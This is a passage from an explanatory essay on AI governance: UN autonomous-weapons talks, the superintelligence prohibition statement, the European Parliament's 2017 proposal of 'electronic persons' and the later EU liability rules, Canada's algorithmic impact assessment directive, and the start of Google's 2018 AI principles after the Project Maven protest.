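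The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to the terms for observers, including campaigners and the European Union. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, the United States preferred non-binding guidelines and planned for them to be drafted over five years. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules at once, but their proposal failed.

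On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years working on a possible agreement. The experts may recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for talking about the weapons "for the 14th year". His criticism is fair, although the new mandate to develop an agreement goes further than the 2021 mandate, which was limited to possible measures.

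The delay may do harm because the weapons are advancing faster than the talks. Activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, while other experts say there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Once armies depend on such weapons, their governments will have more reason to resist a ban.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but the main military powers probably wouldn't join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It still led many other countries to destroy their stocks, but in 2025 five European neighbours of Russia announced that they were leaving it. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same reason to leave whenever they felt threatened by a country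 that still used such weapons.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The last Asilomar principle would allow superintelligence only if its developers serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* was stricter. It called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably. More than 106,000 people signed it.

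The 2017 principle allowed a company to proceed if it believed its aims were good, while the 2025 statement would make it wait until scientists and the public were persuaded. The 2025 position is much easier to turn into law, though legislators would still have to define superintelligence, choose who judges the consensus and find a way to enforce the ban abroad. Tegmark defended that position in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball emphasised competition, the value of experimentation and the practical difficulties of such a policy.

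A serious objection to a ban is that researchers may be unable to agree that a system is safe without building something close to it. A ban would need to allow research on weaker systems, and someone would have to decide where that research stops. The institute could call for a ban without first persuading 90% of the attendees at a conference that included the companies it wanted to restrain.

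## The European Parliament's resolution of 2017: registration, insurance and legal status for robots

In February 2017, a month after the Asilomar conference, the European Parliament asked for binding law. It wanted rules on who pays when a robot injures someone, a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a European agency with expertise in AI. It also asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should one day become "electronic persons" that could owe damages themselves. This suggestion, the last in a list of six, provoked most of the public argument.

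### A request to the Commission

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the Commission to propose a law on questions that members could foresee arising over the next 10 to 15 years. The resolution changed nobody's legal rights, because normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, though Parliament can ask it to do so. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains that the Commission may refuse such a request but must then give its reasons. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, drafted the text for the Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group on robotics in 2015.

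Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017). The European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, wrongly gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. In the minutes, those figures are for a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a passage about liability.

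A request of this kind needs a majority of all members, which was then 376, so the resolution received 20 more votes than it needed. An attempt to delete the clause on electronic persons failed by 313 votes to 285. Members removed a call for a debate on a basic income, and the final text also left out a proposed tax on robots.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

Members described two ways someone injured by a robot could already claim compensation. The victim could sue a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. The victim could instead claim from the manufacturer, without proving carelessness, under the Product Liability Directive, an EU law of 1985. For this, the victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two.

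Both claims might fail if a robot left the factory without a defect and then learned harmful behaviour. Scherer had feared a similar outcome in American courts. In such a case, members wrote, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation".

Parliament overstated the gap in liability law. It acknowledged elsewhere in the resolution that manufacturers, operators, owners and users could be strictly liable, and in some countries they already were. French courts, for example, have long held people responsible for harm done by things in their keeping, even when they were not careless. The gap was widest in countries where victims had to either prove carelessness or rely on the 1985 product liability directive. Even there, a court might have treated an unsafe way of learning as a defect in the robot's design.

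### Registers, recorders and off-switches

The register would cover advanced robots across the EU, but only in categories chosen by the Commission where registration was "relevant and necessary". Members suggested defining a smart robot as one that gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, is not alive and has "at least a minor physical support". The ability to learn was optional. A delivery robot would meet this definition, but a program that ran only on a server would not, so the register would have missed today's large language models.

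A European agency for robotics and AI might manage the register. It would mainly advise public bodies on technical, ethical and regulatory questions, monitor how people used robots and recommend new rules. Like Calo's proposed commission in the United States, it would have had little power of its own.

Members also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to store data on everything the machine did and on the logic behind its decisions. Investigators would have access to the source code and input data after an accident. A recorder can show when a robot changed its route and what its sensors detected. The logic is harder to recover if the robot uses a neural network, because people may not be able to work out why it chose one route over another even from a complete record of the network's calculations. Members thought it "must always be possible" to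 reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand, but in 2017 nobody knew how to do this for large neural networks.

An annex contained a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for the committees that review research, and model "licences" for designers and users. Under the designer's licence, people should be able to tell that they are dealing with a robot, an ethics committee should approve tests in real surroundings, and robots should have obvious "kill switches", though these help only if someone notices the danger in time to press them. Users could not turn a robot into a weapon or use it to collect personal information without explicit consent. The licences were lists of good practice, and no authority would issue or revoke them.

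### Who should pay, and from what money

Parliament asked the Commission to study two approaches to liability in depth and choose between them. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it. Under the risk management approach, liability would fall on the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects, even if someone else had been careless. For a delivery robot, this might be the manufacturer, which can change how the robot learns, or the company that chooses the streets where it works.

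A government could combine these approaches, because strict liability determines what the victim has to prove and risk management determines who pays. For example, a law could make the person best able to control the risk strictly liable.

Members added that liability should reflect how much instruction people had given the robot and how autonomous it was, and that the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that person's responsibility should be. This might be a fair way for companies to divide the compensation among themselves, but it would be a poor rule for an injured pedestrian, who cannot find out who taught the robot what.

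Compulsory insurance, modelled on car insurance, would ensure that money was available to compensate victims. Car insurance mainly covers mistakes by drivers, but robot insurance would have to cover everyone from the programmer to the user. Where no insurance existed, a fund would compensate victims. The Commission was also to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how far the fund covered damage to property.

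In the debate before the vote, Kaja Kallas, later the prime minister of Estonia, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, she feared that they would shift all responsibility onto manufacturers or robots and leave users passive. This is a reasonable objection to making manufacturers alone strictly liable, but it does not apply to a law that makes the company using the robot pay, as car insurance makes a car's owner pay.

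### What "electronic persons" meant

On legal status, Parliament asked the Commission to consider "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots "make autonomous decisions or otherwise interact with third parties independently", for example by negotiating contracts.

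In law, a person is anything that can hold rights or owe duties, including a company, which has no mind or feelings. A company can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, and its shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts. An electronic person could be a much more limited version of this, with a fund to pay claims and a human representative to answer them in court. Members of the Parliament did not ask for robots to have a right to life, wages or a vote.

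The case for such a status is that the victim would always have someone to sue. The fund would pay without anyone having to establish whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner had caused the harm, and it would remain if the manufacturer went bankrupt. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo had compared this idea to the Roman *peculium*, a sum that a master let a slave use for business. People who traded with the slave could claim up to that sum, but the rest of the master's property was normally safe.

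### One accident under three sets of rules

Suppose a company uses small delivery robots that learn faster routes from experience. One of them starts taking a short cut through a service yard, which nobody told it to do and nobody notices. One evening it comes out of the yard onto the pavement, hits a pedestrian and breaks her hip, costing her €100,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

In 2017, in a country that required proof of carelessness, she could sue the delivery company. But the company had maintained the robot and followed the manual, and a court might accept that it could not have foreseen the short cut. She could also claim from the manufacturer under the 1985 directive, but she would have to prove a defect, and the manufacturer held most of the evidence. The manufacturer could reply that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, because the robot learned the route later,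 or that the science of the time could not have revealed the danger. She could answer that the learning system itself was defective, since it let the robot adopt a route without checking that it was safe. She might win, but she would need expensive experts and might get nothing.

If the delivery company were strictly liable and had to be insured, she would only have to prove that the robot hit her and caused her injury. She could find the insurer through the register, and it would pay the €100,000. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and she would not have to wait while they argued about the learning system. If the company had broken the law by not insuring the robot, the compensation fund would pay.

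If the robot were an electronic person, she would sue the robot itself. If its fund contained €60,000, she would receive that sum quickly. The clause left open whether the people behind the robot would remain liable for the other €40,000. If they did, she would have to pursue them under the old rules, with the same difficulties, and if they did not, she would lose that money.

Another paragraph of the resolution is hard to reconcile with that last result. Except for harm to property, it opposed any limit on damages "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent". A legislature following this principle would have to keep people liable for the shortfall or ensure that the fund could cover any injury.

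Covering every injury from separate funds would be very wasteful. If 10,000 robots each had a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing an accident like this one, they would cause about ten accidents a year, costing €1 million in total. Giving each robot its own fund of €100,000 would require owners to set aside €1 billion. With insurance, owners could meet the same claims for about €100 per robot each year, plus the insurer's costs. A single fund could instead cover all the robots, but that would be a form of insurance, which does not require robots to be persons.

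### The open letter of 2018

In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter against legal personality for robots, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). She feared that the Commission would include it in its first strategy on AI, which was then in preparation. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed by the time the letter appeared in April. UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatories.

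The signatories called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They thought Parliament had overestimated robots because of science fiction and a few sensational news stories, presumably including one from October 2017, when Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot. According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they also accused Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. This charge was easy to make because Parliament's resolution opened with Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague.

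The signatories considered and rejected three legal models for robots. Robots with the legal status of human beings would gain rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. Robots with the legal status of companies would need human beings to represent and direct them. A trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, would also need a human trustee.

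Their first objection is weak, because a law can make something liable for damages without giving it dignity or citizenship, as company law shows. The other two are sound but do not rule out the status, since the law could require the owner to appoint a representative. But they show that people would still have to provide the money and make the decisions, so it is hard to see what the robot's legal personality would add.

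The signatories also raised a more serious objection, that the status would let manufacturers "off the hook", as MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) put it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had illustrated the danger in 2017 with the International Tin Council, which several governments had created to stabilise the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. British courts held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the governments, because the council was a separate legal person. A robot manufacturer could similarly use an underfunded electronic person to avoid paying for harm its robots caused.

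A supporter of electronic persons could reply that companies already protect their shareholders like this, and that most countries accept it because it encourages investment. The comparison works better for robots that make contracts than for robots that injure strangers. A bank can check a company's accounts and demand security before lending to it, but a pedestrian hit by a robot had no chance to check the robot's fund beforehand.

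Delvaux replied to the letter on 13 April. According to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences. The record of the debate, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), supports her. She opened the debate by saying nobody proposed to treat robots as human beings. Therese Comodini Cachia, who spoke for the largest political group, said the report was prescriptive on only one point: that robots are not human. The resolution placed responsibility on people "at least at the present stage".

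Delvaux was right that the critics had treated an option for study as a decision. But members had kept electronic persons on the list of options after some of their colleagues attacked the idea as "pure science fiction", so the experts had reason to warn the Commission against it. Her reply also did not answer their objection about manufacturers.

If a robot's owner had disappeared, or an AI program went on trading after the company that made it had closed, electronic personality would help a victim only if someone had already set money aside. People who intend to abandon a machine are unlikely to set it aside voluntarily, but a law can require them to without making the machine a person.

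### From expert advice to a withdrawn directive

During the 2017 debate, Commissioner Carlos Moedas pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was reviewing the Product Liability Directive. The Commission responded formally in May. According to the National Law Review, it announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for self-driving cars, and funding for research. In March 2018 the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* (2018) invited experts to join a group on liability and new technologies. The strategy that Nevejans had worried about appeared the following month and did not propose electronic persons.

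The expert group published its advice in November 2019. It saw no need to give machines legal personality, because even the harm done by fully autonomous ones generally comes from risks that existing people or companies can be held responsible for. It recommended strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public places, and compulsory insurance in some cases. It also took up the recorder idea, proposing that if a manufacturer failed to provide a suitable log or withheld the data, a court could require the manufacturer to disprove what the log would have shown.

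In October 2020 Parliament itself abandoned the idea of electronic persons. It stated in a new resolution that AI systems had no legal personality, and asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. It suggested capping compensation for death or injury at €2 million, although in 2017 members had warned against limiting damages just because a machine had caused the harm.

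In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive rather than strict liability for operators. The directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. In the example of the delivery robot, this might have helped the pedestrian if the delivery company had ignored an instruction to supervise new routes, but not if it had done everything properly.

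In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against companies that use AI carelessly therefore still depend mostly on national law. This matters especially to people who suffer only financial loss, such as a loan applicant whom a faulty program wrongly rejects, because the product liability rules do not cover that kind of loss.

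### The Product Liability Directive of 2024

The EU adopted the other proposal of September 2022, a revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so for some years the outcome of a claim may depend on when the manufacturer first sold the robot.

The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. This removes the requirement for a physical body that Parliament had put in its definition of a smart robot. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

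When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to learn after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if software or missing safety updates within its control caused the defect.

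These changes would help the pedestrian if she were hit by a robot first sold in 2027. Once she had presented a plausible claim, she could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective. If the technology made proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she would only have to show that a defect was likely.

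Her claim would still require a defect, and the manufacturer could argue that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge available, unless her country had excluded this defence. In 2017, Parliament had described strict liability as requiring only damage and a causal link. The directive therefore only partly closes the gap that members had identified.

The directive contains much less of what Parliament proposed on insurance. It does not require robot manufacturers or operators to insure themselves. Where no liable company can pay, member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money. However, the directive ended member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products, which fits what Parliament had wanted in 2017.

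The AI Act of 2024 included some of the other ideas. It requires a public register, automatic logs and a means of stopping the system for many high-risk uses, though these duties have not yet taken effect. The EU has not created a separate robotics agency, the licences for designers and users never became law, and no EU law makes a robot a legal person. If an uninsured company's robot injures a pedestrian and the robot's manufacturer has gone bankrupt, whether the pedestrian receives any compensation may still depend on the country where the injury happened.

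## Impact assessments for government algorithms, 2018–2019

In an algorithmic impact assessment, a public body writes down how an automated system is likely to affect people and publishes the result before using the system. The European Parliament, by contrast, had mainly been concerned with who should pay after a robot injured someone. Researchers in New York published a detailed plan for impact assessments in April 2018, and a year later Canada's government made its own version compulsory for federal departments.

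By 2018, public bodies in North America were using software to help judges set bail, direct police patrols, rate teachers and sort benefit claims. The people affected often did not know about the software, and those who did could seldom find out how it had reached its result. In 2012 the data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police free use of software that looked for people likely to be involved in gang violence. Because the city bought nothing, the city council had little chance to ask about the software. A journalist revealed the arrangement in February 2018, and within weeks the mayor's office decided to let the contract expire.

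Officials often knew little more than the public about the algorithms their governments used. A media law class at the University of Maryland asked all fifty states for records on the programs their courts used to predict reoffending. The replies varied too much to compare, and students sometimes had to explain to the officials what these programs were.

### AI Now's framework

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, proposed a procedure that an agency would complete before committing to a system, even one it received as a gift. The agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system. If the definition is too broad, officials will have to assess tools as simple as a spell-checker. A definition that covers only software that profiles individuals will miss programs that predict which streets will have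 the most crime.

The agency would then list the systems it used or planned to use, with the purpose and reach of each. It would assess each system for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and explain how it would deal with them. It would publish a plan for giving outside researchers access, for example within six months of launch. Many kinds of bias show up only across thousands of decisions, so explaining one person's result would not reveal them. Suppliers would have to waive trade secrecy over information needed for this work, such as test results.

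Members of the public could comment on all these documents. They could also complain to an oversight body, and then go to court, if the agency left out a system or ignored a serious problem. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

Algorithmic impact assessments drew heavily on environmental law. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study a major project's environmental effects and let the public comment before approving it. Reisman and colleagues credit this requirement with making agencies more sensitive to the environment, but they also describe a failure in Corpus Christi, Texas. Officials there assessed a highway plan without foreseeing that it would further cut off a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later won a settlement worth millions of dollars.

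Another weakness of environmental assessment is that the law obliges agencies to study environmental harm but not to avoid it, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1989. AI Now's framework was meant to be stronger, because a successful challenge could stop an agency from using a system. But Reisman and colleagues gave judges no clear test for this, saying only that a system should not go ahead if it "fails to benefit affected communities". They also worried that outside researchers would end up doing the checking unpaid, and suggested that governments pay auditors or fund an independent body like an inspector general's office.

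### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, was working on its own version at the same time. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply. It covered software that made or recommended an official decision about someone outside the government, such as whether to grant a benefit. It did not cover national security systems or any system departments had developed or bought before April 2020.

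The Canadian version kept AI Now's self-assessment and public notice. It left out the comment period, the guaranteed access for researchers and the right to challenge an assessment. Anyone who was refused a benefit could still appeal the refusal through the usual channels.

Officials complete a questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they launch it. It had around 60 questions in 2019, according to the OECD (2019). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. Answers about risks add up to a raw score of at most 169, and answers about safeguards add up to a separate score of at most 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points (62 or more) may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score.

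The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a disability benefit, and its officials' answers produce these points:

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Invented system |
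|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, and the people served | 22 | 11 |
| System | What it can do and who built it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Whether people can explain it, and whether it keeps learning | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 52 | 32 |
| Data | Personal information, its sources and its accuracy | 55 | 28 |
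| Total | | 169 | 90 |

The raw score of 90 is 53 per cent of the maximum, so the system is at Level III. If the department has 62 safeguard points, it deducts 13.5 from the raw score. The result is 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II.

The level determines what the department must do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) sets these main requirements:

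| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | Two experts, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | A plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The notice, plus a published account of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must make the final decision | Same as Level III |
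| Explanation | A general one for common results | One with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

In the example, a person must make the final decision on every application if the system has 61 safeguard points, but with 62 the software may refuse people a disability benefit on its own. The deduction encourages departments to add safeguards, but it also lets them avoid one of the most important, which is having a person make the final decision.

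The instruction that officials "select the lowest score option" when they do not know an answer is harder to defend. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit. But for questions about risk, the lowest score indicates the least risk, so a department that has not found out how long a decision's effects will last can score lower than one that has.

### New York's task force and a bill in Congress

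In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City council member, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of programs they used to make decisions about residents. The council instead created a task force to recommend rules, and the mayor appointed it in May 2018. The AI Now Institute called the task force the first of its kind in the United States.

The task force had no power to make agencies give it information, and some members complained publicly that the city would not even tell them which systems it used. Members also disagreed about how to define an automated decision system, since a broad definition might have included ordinary spreadsheets. Their report of November 2019 made only general recommendations, and the mayor responded by creating a post to oversee the city's algorithms. The council had not required agencies to disclose their systems before asking the task force how to assess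 them. AI Now's proposal would have avoided this problem, because it had each agency publish a definition and a list of its systems before assessing any of them. A 2022 city law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

Three Democrats in Congress tried to extend assessments to businesses. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes that their Algorithmic Accountability Act of April 2019 would have covered companies with large numbers of users. It would also have covered any company with data on more than a million people. These companies would have had to check high-risk systems for inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy, and correct the problems they found. But they could have kept the results secret, so outsiders could not have checked them. Congress did not pass the bill, and later versions have not become law.

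### What Canadian departments have published

Canadian departments were slow to assess their algorithms. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that the only assessment so far had come from the Treasury Board, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry one out. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven, according to its *CIMM* (2023). In 2024 an article in The Conversation counted only 18 across the government, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22. More have followed, including one in November 2025 for a model that helps officials decide whether foreign students may extend their stay.

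The government's first public register of its AI systems also appeared in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations, far more than the numbers above. But comparing the two totals does not give a rate of compliance, because not every system needs an assessment. A program that translates memos, for example, makes no decision about anyone, so it needs none. Of the registered systems, 86 per cent were for internal use and 44 per cent were still in development.

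It is also unclear which programs the Directive covers. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces" a person's judgement. Since 2018 the immigration department has used a program called Chinook, which condenses visa applications so that officers can decide them faster. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic. The department replied that Chinook was built on Microsoft Excel, was not AI, and made no decisions. Such a program could still do harm, since an officer who reads only a summary may miss a document that would have changed the decision.

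The assessments also vary in quality. An official acknowledged this to the World Privacy Forum but said that they had improved. One of the weaker ones is Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, on a model for unemployment benefits. The department receives about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate a claim, and had more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close old claims for which the model predicts no change.

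Officials rated the model's effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact". In the same answer, they wrote that the model correctly identified unchanged claims 90 per cent of the time, and that the worst error would be to miss someone who was owed more. If this means one in ten of the closed claims should have changed, closing 100,000 would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. They also used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the effect on people's rights would be small.

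The model was rated Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice. The department planned to have staff check claims at random and promised to recalculate the claim of anyone who asked about it. But people are unlikely to ask about a mistake if nobody has told them that software closed their claim.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a more sensitive system, which sorts applications for temporary visas. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The immigration department rated the system Level II overall and judged that it had little or no effect on rights. The researchers point out that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and that many of the documents the department mentions, including those on its bias tests, are not public.

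They then compared the assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. One user asked why a friend had been refused a visa for a four-hour layover despite having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. Others asked how long they would wait, sometimes because they hoped a parent could arrive before a baby was born. This is limited evidence against the software, because officers made the refusals and only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts fell into groups specifically about these visas. The complaints about waiting are more relevant, because the software sorts applications for processing and the department gave little detail about how this affected the outcome.

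The peer review of the same system was more useful. Reviewers from the National Research Council recommended trying more complex models. The department kept its simpler decision trees because they were easier to explain, a choice that anyone can now read about and dispute.

### Can agencies grade themselves?

A department has less work to do if it gives itself a low score, and the procedure makes this easy. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, officials may use the questionnaire as many times as they like, and the government does not store their answers. They could therefore change a doubtful answer until the score falls, without anyone seeing the earlier attempts. The studies of Canada's system do not show that departments have done this, but governments have a poor record with other kinds of impact assessment. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment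 in governments*, a review of research, found that officials often do the minimum and start too late to influence the policy.

Supporters of self-assessment reply that a written record lets other people check the work. The unemployment case supports this, since the 90 per cent figure and the repeated answers come from the department's own document. The questionnaire is also public, so a critic can enter different answers and see whether the level changes. Without the Directive, outsiders might never have learned that the model existed.

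The reply is weaker if the record appears after launch, or if no reader can make the department act. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat addressed the first problem in April 2023 by requiring departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review, at least in summary, before using a system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the same amendments extended the Directive to services inside government. Further changes in June 2025 added more detailed questions and made senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

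The second problem remains because a department still chooses its own reviewer, who may be another official or a paid contractor, and the Treasury Board staff who oversee compliance work for the same government. An independent auditor who rescored a sample of systems each year, and could raise their impact levels, would remove much of the temptation for departments to score their systems too low.

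Assessments could also involve the people affected. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision trial in San José, California. They ask who should pay for such work and how an organisation will respond to the findings. Residents may spot harms that officials overlook, but an agency with no duty to respond can ignore what they find.

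### Duties in 2026

Canada's Directive is still mandatory for federal institutions. In April 2025, the White House told US federal agencies to assess the impact of any AI with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave them a year to comply, though senior agency officials may grant waivers. Because the requirement was issued as guidance to agencies, a president can withdraw it without Congress.

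In the European Union, organisations have had to assess high-risk uses of personal data since May 2018, but do not have to publish the results. The AI Act will add an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, mainly for public bodies, when its postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. Dutch public bodies have already tried a similar assessment. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported a strong need to share the results, for example where several municipalities use the same algorithm and would otherwise each repeat the work.

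## Google's AI principles and advisory council, 2018–2019

Canada's Directive applied only to government departments. The companies that built most AI systems had no comparable duty, and they began writing rules for themselves in 2016. In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a military contract, Google published seven objectives for its AI work and named four applications it would not pursue. Google appointed an outside council to advise it on these principles, but the council lasted nine days. In 2025, Google dropped the four exclusions.

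### The Partnership on AI

The companies' first joint effort was the Partnership on AI, announced on 28 September 2016. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, described it as a forum for open discussion that would also develop best practices. Apple joined the five founding companies a few months later. The board has equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. According to the Partnership on AI, directors do not decide what individual projects conclude, which prevents the founding companies from suppressing findings that would hurt their profits.

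The Partnership on AI could require very little of its members. Under its *Tenets*, they "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight commitments, which include opposing AI that would violate human rights. The tenets set no test or penalty for a breach. A company could therefore join, pay its annual contribution and change nothing about its products. Fortune (2016) reported that the founders also announced that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

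Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. According to VentureBeat, the Partnership had published a guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. An organisation that includes both sellers and opponents of a technology is unlikely to call for a ban. Baidu, the only Chinese member, also left in 2020, citing the membership fees and its finances.

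The Partnership has had more success with narrower questions. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI failures, which now holds more than 1,000 reports. The Partnership's *Progress Through Partnership* says that Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring people to label data, and that 16 organisations reported on how they had applied its guidance on AI-generated media. These are the Partnership's own examples, and companies reported on themselves. The Partnership did not announce an annual report on whether such efforts produce results until 2026, its tenth year. Companies supplied 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). All the founding companies are still partners, and so is the AI Now Institute, one of the industry's main critics.

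### Project Maven and the staff protest

Google's AI principles began with a dispute over drones. In April 2017 the US deputy secretary of defence created Project Maven to bring machine learning into military work more quickly. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) gave the project the first task of helping to analyse drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. The military had millions of hours of video, far more than its analysts could watch. Software would find objects in the footage, classify them and alert an analyst. An officer on the project told the Department of Defense's news service that it would start with 38 classes of object.

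Google signed an 18-month contract for part of this work in September 2017. When employees raised concerns, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. More than 3,000 of them replied in an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which the Guardian published as *We work for Google* (2018). They argued that once Google had delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with these tasks. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

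More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

### Seven objectives and four exclusions

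Pichai published the principles on 7 June, two months after OpenAI had published its own Charter. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. Its AI should:

- benefit society;
- avoid unfair bias;
- be built and tested for safety;
- be accountable to people;
- protect privacy;
- meet high scientific standards;
- be available for uses that fit these principles.

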